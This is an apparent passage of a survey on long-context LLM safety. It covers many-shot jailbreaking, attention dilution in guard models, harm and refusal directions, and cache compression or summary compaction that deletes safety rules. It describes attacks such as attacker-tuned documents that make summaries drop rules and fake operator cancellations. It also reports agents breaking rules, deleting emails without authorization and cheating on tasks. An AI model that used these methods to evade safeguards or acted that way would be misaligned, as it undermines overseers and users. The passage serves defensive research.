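In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did change the slope in Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 items, including ordinary conversations, number puzzles intended to preserve in-context learning, and many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal. They also tested input sanitization, in which software strips the user's text of the special markers that identify the speaker. An imaginary dialogue then has to use made-up speaker labels, as half of the many-shot training prompts did.

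The table shows the percentage of answers that were appropriate at the largest number of examples, which was 28 for the second new source and 48 for the others. Each figure is the average of two AI judges' verdicts.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as in training | 55 | 99 | 98 | 97.5 |
| Harmful questions, first new source | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
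| Harmful questions, second new source | 78.5 | 100 | 96 | 99.5 |
| Prompts that elicit insults | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

On three of the four sets, fine-tuning removed the downward slope, so adding examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the first set, a slope remained, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers at around 256 examples.

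Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their result and that of Anil and colleagues to the made-up labels in their own training data. Another likely reason is the range of lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and never tested more than 48 examples. The slopes they found may not stay flat beyond the lengths used in training. They also treated the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, although Kim and colleagues ran the same model at 128,000. The 256 examples at which they expect trouble would take about 32,000 tokens, which fits easily in the larger window.

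In this case, protecting the model against many-shot prompting did not damage ordinary in-context learning, as Anil and colleagues had warned it might. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original at labelling digits as even or odd, a task it could learn only from examples. It scored 7.73 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference well within chance. It also refused fewer harmless requests. But in long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers in 52% to 59% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style.

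### Changing the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tried changing the prompt instead of the model. With 205 examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded on requests for deceptive content 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals at the front lowered this only to 54%, but putting a warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. They did not measure whether the warning made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

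In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one example of a refused request after the user's own request. On HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. (The paper's main table gives these as results for 32 attack examples, but its text gives the undefended rates as 63.5% at 64 examples and 39.5% at 256.) With the added refusal, scores on general tests fell by at most half a point, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

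In Llama-3.1-8B, a refusal example left the success rate at 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, but at 42.5% when placed in the middle. This matches Dai and Patel's finding that the last examples in a prompt have the most influence, and it may explain why Anil and colleagues' refusals at the front had so little effect.

Chen and colleagues explain many-shot prompting as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning. They found that as the number of examples grew from 1 to 16, the model's activations at the last token of the input drifted from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. This drift could mean that the model stops detecting the harm, or only that it is about to comply, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a full prompt reflect whether the model will refuse.

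The mathematics behind the fine-tuning explanation is weaker than Chen and colleagues claim. A key step defines the activations produced by the examples as those of a fine-tuned model, which assumes the equivalence they set out to prove. The formula also averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so it does not explain why more examples have a stronger effect.

### Results on recent models

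Some recent models still show the effect. Dai and Patel reported it in June 2026 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model released that year, although GPT-oss-20b, from 2025, was nearly immune. Chen and colleagues reported results for older commercial models in May 2026. With 256 examples, success rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at about 10% in the main comparison.

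*For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) reported that prompts with 256 examples never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of 50 and 80 harmful requests. OpenAI's safety filter blocked the prompts before the model could answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused. GPT-5.6 Sol is also older than GPT-6 Astra. Anil and colleagues' 2024 figures don't measure success rates for today's leading services, but these results don't show that the newest models have lost the underlying tendency either.

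### Overruled judgment or lost input

Many-shot prompting with harmful examples works mainly by overriding the model's safety judgment. The request comes at the end of the prompt, and a model that carries it out must have read it. Adding a warning or a single refusal example usually restores the refusal without making the request easier to find, so the model can evidently still recognize the harm. The effects of the examples' content and order also suggest that the model is learning from them.

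Kim and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that a model's safety judgment may lose part of its input. In some Llama models, long text with no harmful examples helped an override instruction succeed, perhaps because the models no longer gave enough weight to the harm in the request. The success rates cannot show whether this happened, since a model would give the same answer whether it overlooked the harm or recognized it but followed the override instruction.

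Making sure that the answering model reads every word does not stop it from learning from harmful examples. A separate guard has an easier task, because harmful text fills the whole many-shot prompt. Checking the prompt in chunks would also limit how many examples the guard reads at once. The guard's task is harder when a single harmful request follows a long harmless text, because it has to find the request.

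## Measurements of attention and harm signals inside models

Researchers who can inspect a model's internals have several ways to tell whether a harmful request had too little influence on the model's judgment or something else overrode that judgment. They can measure how much attention the model gives a passage, how strongly its scores favour one verdict over another, and how far its activations lie along directions that track harm or refusal. They can also change one of these quantities and see whether the verdict changes.

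### Attention and verdict scores in six guards

For *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues measured attention inside six of the guards in their study: Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. A guard produces its verdict at the last token of its input, so they measured how that token divided its attention between the harmful passage, the filler and the template (the guard's own instructions and formatting), averaged over all heads and layers.

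As the texts grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. This dilution is much milder than fixed scores would produce. If a token's score stayed 5 points above the filler's, the same growth in length would cut its weight about 80-fold. In a single head with fixed scores, the passage and the template would also lose attention by the same factor, because the filler enlarges the softmax sum they share. But in most of the guards, the template's share fell only slightly. Some heads may attend mainly to the template at any length, or the scores may change as the text grows.

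When the researchers instead filled the text with copies of the harmful passage, attention to it was higher at the longest length than at the shortest. Length alone therefore did not reduce attention to harmful content.

Chen and colleagues also compared the scores that each guard gave to its two possible answers:

margin = score("unsafe") − score("safe")

If these are the only options, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), which is 88% for a margin of 2, 50% for 0 and 12% for −2. The margin can therefore show that a guard is becoming less certain before its verdict changes. On harmful passages, all six guards had lower margins at 32,768 words than at 256, and several guards' margins fell below zero.

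Attention, margin and recall all fall with length, so they would be correlated even if none of them affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove each quantity's trend with length before comparing them. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. If attention affected recall only through the margin, and the relationships were linear, the last figure should equal the product of the other two. That product is 0.54, very close to the measured 0.56.

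This is weaker evidence than it seems. The sign of the margin largely determines the verdict, so a strong correlation between margin and recall is almost inevitable. Removing the trend with length does not remove the differences between guards, so the 0.56 might only mean that guards that pay more attention to harmful passages are better guards. That could be true even if dilution caused none of the misses. The 48 measurements are also far from independent, because they come from only six guards. Chen and colleagues describe the result as "mediation consistency, not strict causality".

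### Attention in individual trials

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to retrieve a four-digit code from one sentence in a longer text. Across 126,473 trials, attention to that sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the sentence's share of attention in selected heads fell to about 0.35. Below that, the loss rose steeply. A similar threshold in guards could explain why a three- to fivefold fall in attention reduces their recall so much.

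In Liu's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B still recalled at least 96% of the codes among 32,000 tokens of neutral text, so harmless filler did not cause that fall. The model's accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% when the filler sentences had the same form as the one containing the code and some of them gave a different code for the same word.

This seems to contradict *LongGuard*, where ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to make guards miss harmful passages. The models' different tasks may explain this. Liu's question repeated the wording of the sentence that contained the code, so an attention head could find that sentence by matching words. A guard has to detect anything harmful, whatever its wording, so ordinary text may draw more of its attention away. Liu did not test whether changing the models' attention changed their accuracy, so these results are also correlational.

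### Boosting the heads that find harmful passages

Attention to the harmful passage varies widely between heads, which an average over all heads does not show. In Chen and colleagues' six guards, the 5% of heads that attended most to the passage accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention it received. The researchers then ranked the heads by how much more attention each head gave to a token of the passage than to a token of filler, and by how consistently it did so at different lengths. The top 5% in this ranking were mostly in the middle and later layers.

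Training a model as a guard seems to strengthen the attention heads that focus on harmful passages rather than create them. The heads that attended most to these passages were largely the same in each guard and in the general-purpose model it came from. But when the input was 32,768 words long, the guards' top heads gave the harmful passage an average of 3% to 15% of their attention, 1.8 to 5.3 times as much as in the original models.

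Chen and colleagues tested whether these heads affect the verdict by multiplying the heads' attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8 and rescaling the weights to sum to one. On texts of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the selected heads do contribute to the verdict.

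However, 6.4 points is a small gain for such a large boost. Multiplying by eight raises a head's attention to the passage from 3% to 20%, or from 15% to 59%. Hiding everything except the passage had raised recall by 22.4 points, from 47.8% to 70.2%, so the boost achieved less than a third of that improvement. One likely reason is that the boost changed only the last token's attention, and only in 5% of the heads. Other tokens can also carry information about the passage to the last token, and the boost did not restore the information they had lost.

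### Lost input and misjudgment

Taken at face value, the 22.4-point gain means that lost input caused roughly 43% of the guards' misses. Of the 52.2 misses in every 100 passages, 22.4 would be due to the surrounding text, and the guards would have misjudged the other 29.8 even without it.

This calculation assumes that a guard would recognize every passage it caught in a full text if it saw that passage alone. But the guards flagged 24.0% of the inputs when only filler was visible. If they flagged full texts at the same rate when they could not recognize the passage alone, about 7 of those 29.8 passages would count as catches, leaving 23 misses due to misjudgment. The other 30 misses, or 57% of the total, would be due to the surrounding text.

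Hiding the filler may also have impaired the guards. In Liu's test at 32,000 tokens, masking neutral filler so that the model could not attend to it cut accuracy by 46 points, although the same filler did not lower accuracy when visible. Masking leaves a long gap between the positions of the remaining tokens, and Liu attributes the drop to this gap, which models don't encounter in training. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) had attributed similar losses to length itself.

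If masking harmed Chen and colleagues' guards in the same way, their true recall on isolated passages is higher than 70.2%. The same six guards averaged 79% recall on the benchmark's 256-word texts, despite some filler. The passages differed, but if 79% is used instead of 70.2%, the estimated share of misses caused by surrounding text would be 59%, or 69% after allowing for correct flags made by chance.

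So lost input probably accounts for between 40% and 70% of the misses on these long texts. The real uncertainty is wider than this range, because the 47.8% starting point does not match the main benchmark, where the six guards averaged 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768. The researchers may have weighted the lengths or counted badly formatted answers differently.

The share must also depend on length, since more filler can cause more misses without making the harmful passage itself harder to recognize. But even with no surrounding text, these guards would still miss between a fifth and a third of the harmful passages.

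### Why attention is imperfect evidence of use

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a token's influence depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, so a token with a large weight and a small value vector contributes little. For example, a token with 60% of the weight and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a token with only 5% of the weight and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.10.

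Many heads give much of their attention to an "attention sink", often the first token of the text, whatever its meaning. In five language models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the sink's value was typically a tenth to a third the size of other tokens' values. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several image-processing models. Sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within an image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as large as the full output of the attention step. In some layers of Gemma 4, however, sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output substantially. Depending on the model, attention to a guard's template may therefore overstate the template's effect on the verdict.

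Researchers have disputed what attention weights mean since before today's large models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different sets of weights could produce the same prediction. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply objected that these artificial weights performed less reliably than the ones the models had learned. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that the token with the highest weight often matters more than the others, but that in many cases removing it has little effect.

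Low attention from the last token to a passage doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage, because information about it can also reach the last token through other tokens. Attention measurements show one route by which content can reach the verdict, but only a causal test can show how much that route affects the verdict.

### What a causal test requires

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to distinguish three levels of evidence. If a layer's activations predict refusal, that shows an association. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows a causal effect on the prompts tested, but not that no other mechanism is involved or that the effect will extend to new attacks. The third level concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular request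 it accepted.

Chen and colleagues' correlations are evidence at the first level, and their interventions are evidence at the second. Counting the individual misses caused by the filler would require comparing each guard's verdicts on the same text with and without the filler. The researchers ran both conditions on the same texts, but their published figures are averages, so the share of lost input has to be estimated.

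*LongGuard*'s interventions also test only one side of the causal claim. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains how to copy activations from one run of a model into another. For a guard, one run could use a short text in which it catches the harmful passage, and the other a long text in which it misses the same passage. Activations from the short run are sufficient to restore the "unsafe" verdict if copying them into the long run does so. They are necessary for catching the passage if replacing them with the long run's activations makes the guard miss it in the short text.

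Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results. In one of the guide's examples, restoring a single neuron's output is enough to bring back the behaviour, but disrupting any of three components destroys it. Both of Chen and colleagues' interventions made the harmful passage more prominent, so they test sufficiency. A test of necessity would reduce attention to the passage in a short text to the level found in a long one. If recall then fell by about as much as it does in long texts, the case for dilution would be much stronger.

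### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model that answers requests can also register harm and comply anyway. To find the refusal direction, the researchers behind *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. If r is this difference scaled to length one, and x is a token's activations, they removed the direction by replacing x with

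x − (x · r) r

at every layer and token. This leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. The fact that models then complied with harmful requests shows that refusal depends on this direction, but not that the direction represents harm.

Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1, so the two were almost at right angles. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse, so the researchers could not show from refusals alone that the two had different functions. They therefore also asked models whether a request could cause harm, and the models had to answer "Certainly" or "No".

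With the refusal direction added, the answer for a harmless request generally stayed "No". A reader objected that this is the correct answer, not a refusal to respond. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may mainly produce words with a refusing meaning. An example in their slides supports this. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this test means the request is not harmful. The experiment therefore separates a signal about harm from a tendency to say no, though that tendency may be narrower than the word "refusal" suggests.

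Several later studies found a similar separation:

- *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found in a multilingual model that the harm signal was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that produced a refusal grew towards the later ones. The two were nearly at right angles in every layer.
- *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. After one pass, a probe could already separate harmful from harmless prompts very well, but the direction that refusal uses at full depth separated them less well.
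- *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. A single refusal direction is therefore a simplification.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides the most direct causal evidence on what refusal depends on. The study swapped parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs, using the open model OLMo-3. Swapping more of the activations that represent moral content had a growing effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction achieved. So OLMo-3 can have information about why a request is wrong without using it to decide whether to refuse. This may not be true of all models, since refusal in Llama drew on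 broader moral content and the result for Qwen was inconclusive.

Chua and colleagues found that disguised requests affect a model's harm and refusal signals in different ways. Giving the model a persona left the harm signal active but suppressed the refusal signal, so the model's judgment that the request was harmful did not lead it to refuse. Disguising a request as code suppressed both signals. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied. That last result contradicts the paper's summary, which says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, and shows that measuring one direction is not enough to predict what a model will do.

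*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studied models that reason before they answer. It found that in some models with poor safety records, the refusal signal stayed strong throughout the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. This drop looks more like a failure to act on a judgment than a failure to read the request. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that long harmless reasoning can weaken both the refusal signal and attention to the harmful request.

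None of these studies tracked both the harm signal and the refusal signal while adding harmless text to a document. Such an experiment could distinguish a model that missed the harmful content from one that recognized it but did not refuse. Part of the result is predictable because tokens in chatbots attend only to earlier text, so filler placed after a harmful sentence cannot change the activations at that sentence. If the model registers harm there in a short text, it will register the same harm when 30,000 harmless words follow, and any loss must occur when later tokens draw on that information. Filler placed before the sentence can change its activations, so it might weaken the harm signal there.

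## Experiments on deleted context

Filler and many-shot examples leave the harmful content in the model's context, but software that shortens the context to save space may remove that content before the model judges it. The model needs to see both the request and any rule it breaks, and the software can delete either one. Cache compression deletes the entries for individual tokens, while compaction summarizes whole stretches of text.

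### How a compressor chooses what to delete

A compressor scores the stored tokens and keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit a fixed budget. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen et al.) explains that the scoring rules differ widely. StreamingLLM scores tokens by position alone, keeping the first few and the most recent. H2O adds up the attention each token has received so far. SnapKV counts only the attention from the last few tokens of the prompt. None of these scores depends on whether a token belongs to a safety rule or a harmful request. With a budget of a quarter of the tokens, StreamingLLM would delete the harmful sentence in the 30,000-word document unless the sentence was at the very beginning or in roughly the last quarter.

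Partial deletion can do more damage than complete deletion. Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that began with an order not to reveal the instructions that followed, then compressed only the system prompt. At moderate compression, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B kept following the instructions but increasingly recited them when a user asked. The compression methods StreamingLLM and SnapKV had kept far more of the instructions than of the order not to reveal them. At very high compression, the models revealed less again because the instructions had been deleted too.

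Marking the key words of the order as undeletable reduced the leaks with little harm to the models' other work, and so did deleting the same share of tokens from both parts of the prompt. Both changes require someone to specify where the important text is.

### Cache compression and refusal

Deleting tokens from the request itself has less predictable effects. Ni and Lao ran their compression experiments with 10 random seeds and found that attacks on a Llama model succeeded more often, especially when the attack prompts came from a different model.

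Their remedy, AnchorKV, changes the compressor's scores. Ni and Lao first averaged the keys of harmful prompts at one layer and subtracted the average for harmless prompts, which gave a harm direction. They then scored each token as

score = a − λ·ā·h

Here a is the token's usual attention-based importance, and ā is the average importance. h is how far the token's key lies along the harm direction beyond a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Harmful prompts typically averaged about 0.33 above the threshold. At λ = 10, a token at that level loses 3.3 times the average importance, so the compressor will probably delete it.

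With no penalty, attacks succeeded 68% of the time in this test, which used a single random seed. The rate fell to 15% at λ = 1 and 13% at λ = 10, then rose to 55% at λ = 100 and 78% at λ = 300. Ni and Lao explain that a very large penalty overrides the importance scores, so the surviving tokens no longer represent the prompt. At λ = 10, the average score on ordinary long-text tasks was 46.6, compared with 47.6 for the unmodified compressor and 49.2 with no compression.

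The published method exempts the 30% of tokens with the highest importance from the penalty. If the compressor keeps only 25% of the tokens, they all come from that exempt group, so the penalty changes nothing. The test must therefore have used a different setting from the one described.

AnchorKV also fits poorly with Ni and Lao's explanation of the original problem. They suggest that compression weakens refusal by deleting the harmful tokens that would have triggered it, yet AnchorKV works by deleting more of the tokens that resemble harmful ones. It seems to work more like Jiang and colleagues' RobustKV, which makes the answering model lose the request as well.

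According to Ni and Lao, RobustKV typically deletes the 20% of tokens with the least attention in every head. An attacker can try to keep the request from being deleted by drawing more attention to it, but this also makes the model more likely to refuse. Ni and Lao object that harmful tokens need not rank low in every attack, and that an attacker can manipulate the ranking. Still, in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary compression, which is not designed to block attacks. In tests on four model families, some attacks failed because they had drawn attention away from the malicious request, which the compressor then deleted.

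### Measuring refusal under compression

Ni and Lao counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. A model that has lost half of a request may give an irrelevant answer without one, so some of the answers they counted as successes may be harmless. This could account for part of the rebound at high penalties.

Counting refusals by keyword can be badly wrong when the cache is compressed. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of filler, and kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keywords but stayed at about 99% when measured by a trained classifier. A human read the 56 answers on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53, mostly because the model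 had refused in unusual words. For Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword-based rate fell by 57 percentage points while the classifier-based rate stayed at 100%.

These results don't show that AnchorKV's figures are wrong, because the requests were undisguised and stood at the end of the prompt, so they survived compression. On a second set of requests, the classifier did record a fall in refusals, from 97.0% to 92.5%. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) also reports that aggressive compression can harm safety scores disproportionately, perhaps because it breaks up key phrases in system prompts. Compression probably weakens refusal in some cases, but a keyword count can't show by how much.

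### When a summary drops the rule

Compaction gives clearer results, because researchers can read the summary and see what is missing. In *Governance Decay*, Chen built scenarios that state a rule, add harmless work until the history needs compacting, and end with a request that breaks the rule. Software checks the agent's last tool call for a violation, for example by inspecting the address on an email, so no AI judge is needed. Chen ran seven models on nine tasks, three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

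Violations rose from 0% to 30% overall after one compaction, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen never stated a rule, agents took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, since actions such as emailing an outside lawyer are normally helpful.

An AI judge then checked whether the rule had survived in the compacted histories of five models, including some histories that an attacker had tampered with. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Losing a rule therefore seems to have much the same effect as never having had it. Chen suggests that losing it can be worse, because DeepSeek violated rules in 59% of episodes after compaction and in 37% without a rule. But each figure comes from 27 episodes, so the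 difference could be due to chance.

Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company policies, such as a spending limit or an English-only requirement, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models mostly follow those norms without being told to. A test that uses only obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

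The 30% figure also depends on how short the summary has to be, and Chen deliberately set a tight limit. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules kept in the summary fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. After four rounds of compaction, the violation rate reached 78%. Methods that always kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule, caused no violations. Compaction also caused none when the rule was in a system message that the software left intact.

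### Who writes the summary

The agent's own model usually writes the summary. Chen separated summarizing from acting by giving each of three agents summaries written by each of three models. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a violation, with 15 runs per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
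| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's good record came mostly from its own summaries, since it broke the rule in about half of its runs when another model wrote them. After a DeepSeek summary, violation rates ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, so Chen goes too far in concluding that the summarizer, not the agent, causes the failure. Some agents are evidently more cautious than others when they have no rule to follow.

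An attacker can also influence the summary through a document that the agent reads. Chen tested a fixed version of this attack, which led to violations in 28% of episodes, no more than ordinary compaction. A search over several versions was more effective. On the five company policies, the best version for each model produced violations in 65% of Claude's runs, 85% of GLM's and 100% of DeepSeek's. The same bulky document without the hidden instruction produced violations in 40%, 40% and 85% of runs, respectively.

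### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rule outside the history and adds it back word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models, after ordinary compaction and under the fixed attack. It did not make the agents too cautious. In a separate test with three models, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was left in the full context. Pinning the relevant rule among 15 others also did no harm.

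Pinning failed when a recent message impersonated the operator and claimed to cancel the rule. Violations rose to 17%, and adding a note that conversation could not override pinned rules lowered them only to 10%. The real rule and the false cancellation are both text in the same context, and the model can't reliably tell which comes from the operator. Chen argues that a full solution needs a trusted channel outside that text. Pinning also works only for rules that someone can quote, so it does not cover unstated expectations.

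An agent can still break a rule after the rule is restored to its context. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a neutral message such as "continue" led to unauthorized deletions in 30 of 100 sessions. Repeating the rule in that message lowered the number to 13. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. If summaries often distort the task this way, restoring the rule corrects only part of the error.

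### How often summaries lose rules

Estimates of how many rules disappear vary widely. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on such estimates by deliberately removing the rules and measuring the consequences directly. The table compares their results with those of the other studies. Its last column shows violations only for cases where the rule was missing.

| Study and setting | Rules missing from the summary | Violations when missing |
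|---|---|---|
| Chen, nine agent tasks | 78% | 40% |
| Wang and colleagues, email agent | 75% | 37% |
| Wang and colleagues, rules inserted into long histories | 83% | not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, rules found in software issues | at least 71% | not measured |
| Salle and colleagues, programming task, first summary | 31% | not measured |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 19% | not measured |
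| Ying and colleagues, ten kinds of office and technical work | all, by design | 62% |

The low survival rates in Wang and colleagues' main test partly reflect its design. They inserted one rule near the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens, and built the chat histories by joining an average of 128 separate conversations. A summarizer could easily treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date, even though the rule was worded to apply to the whole session. The average also covers very different methods. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost no rules, while GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 7% and 98%, depending on the material. On agent histories, survival also fell steadily with length, from about 90% at 10,000 tokens.

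Salle and colleagues used stronger models and work that the agents had actually done. Their summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist, but the summaries still lost rules. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules against cheating, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Across all models, the average rose from 0.9 in the first summary of a run to 1.9 in the tenth and 2.7 in the thirtieth. Some of this rise may have occurred because the GPT models compacted more often than Claude and so wrote more of the late summaries.

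In 44 real coding sessions, summaries preserved 81% of the users' 269 constraints. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what to change. The agent needs a description of the product to continue its work, but it can continue without the limits. Safety rules are mostly limits, so the 81% average overstates how well summaries preserve them.

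A lost rule leads to harm only if the agent then does something the rule forbade. Salle and colleagues found that cheating in their programming task began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Ying and colleagues give better evidence that losing the rules causes violations. They tested five models, keeping the task, tools and pressure to finish constant. Violations occurred in 62% of 250 runs without the rules and in none of 250 runs with them. In four of the ten kinds of work, they also tested a shortened history that kept the rules and found no violations in 100 runs, so shortening alone didn't cause violations.

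However, keeping rules in view does not guarantee that agents will follow them. In an earlier part of the same study, which used six other kinds of work, agents broke visible rules in 9% of the runs where their tools allowed it. Agents in Shen and colleagues' tests also overlooked visible rules.

### From lost rules to lost requests

The compaction studies measure lost rules, and their results apply only partly to lost requests. They show that a summary can omit an important sentence without warning, and this could equally happen to a harmful request. But an agent can't carry out a request it has completely lost, whereas it can still do what a lost rule forbade.

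A harmful request is also less likely to disappear if it is the agent's current task. Summaries are meant to preserve the task, and in the real coding sessions they nearly always kept what the user wanted built. A sentence buried in an uploaded document is more likely to be deleted, but the agent may open the document again. Salle and colleagues point out that agents can recover much of what compaction deletes by rereading their files, but not a rule that the user stated only in conversation. A harmful request could therefore return to the agent's context after compaction has permanently removed a rule.

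The more worrying case is a request that remains in the context without the details that made it harmful. For example, a user might mention early on that a former partner has cut off contact, and much later ask the agent to find that person's new address. A summary that keeps the name but drops the history would make the request look ordinary. None of these studies tested such a case, so its frequency is unknown.

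Pinning would help there only if someone had recognized the early remark as important. Tirmazi and colleagues' lower bounds rule out a short summary that answers every possible later question, so a person or program must choose what to keep. Rules are fairly easy to pick out because users usually phrase them as rules. Wang and colleagues automated the choice with a small model that reads each user message and copies any constraint into a separate list. The list preserved 90% to 95% of the inserted rules, and compliance on two-option test questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

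That model can itself miss things. It reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a company policy that the agent had retrieved, or a harmful sentence in a document. A harmful detail may also not look important until a later request gives it meaning, and the software may already have deleted it by then.

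## Trials of remedies

Pinning cannot help a check that screens an uploaded document, because nobody knows beforehand which sentence matters, or whether any does. Remedies for this harder case must help the check detect harmful content anywhere in the document, without flagging too many harmless texts or costing too much to run.

### Checking in pieces and sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues' *LongGuard* tested chunked checking on the six guards whose attention it had measured, using non-overlapping pieces of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words.

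Their other method, head sharpening, leaves the text whole and changes the small set of attention heads in the guard that attend most selectively to harmful passages. The researchers had already boosted those heads' attention to a passage whose position they knew, but that position is unknown when a guard is in use. Sharpening therefore divides all the attention scores in those heads by a temperature below 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every gap between two scores. In a text of 32,000 tokens, a token that leads all others by 5 points would lead by 10, and its attention weight would rise from 0.46% to 41%. A filler token in the lead would gain just as much, so sharpening helps only in heads that already favour harmful text.

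The best setting varied with the length of the text, so Chen and colleagues built a routing table. They used 70% of the benchmark's passages to find the best setting for each of the eight lengths, separately for prompts and answers, with "change nothing" as one option. In use, the guard first checks the whole text normally. If the verdict is "unsafe", it stands. Otherwise, software looks up the text's length in the table and runs the guard again with the setting listed there.

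The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines unsafe recall, R, with precision, P, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On the remaining passages, the six guards' mean F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0 with chunked checking and to 76.4 with head sharpening. Chunked checking removed most of the effect of length: F1 fell from 85.0 at 256 words to 79.4 at 32,768, compared with a fall from 82.7 to 40.2 for the unaided guards. No single sharpening setting scored above 56.2 at the longest length, perhaps because sharpening changed at most a tenth of the heads and left the others diluted.

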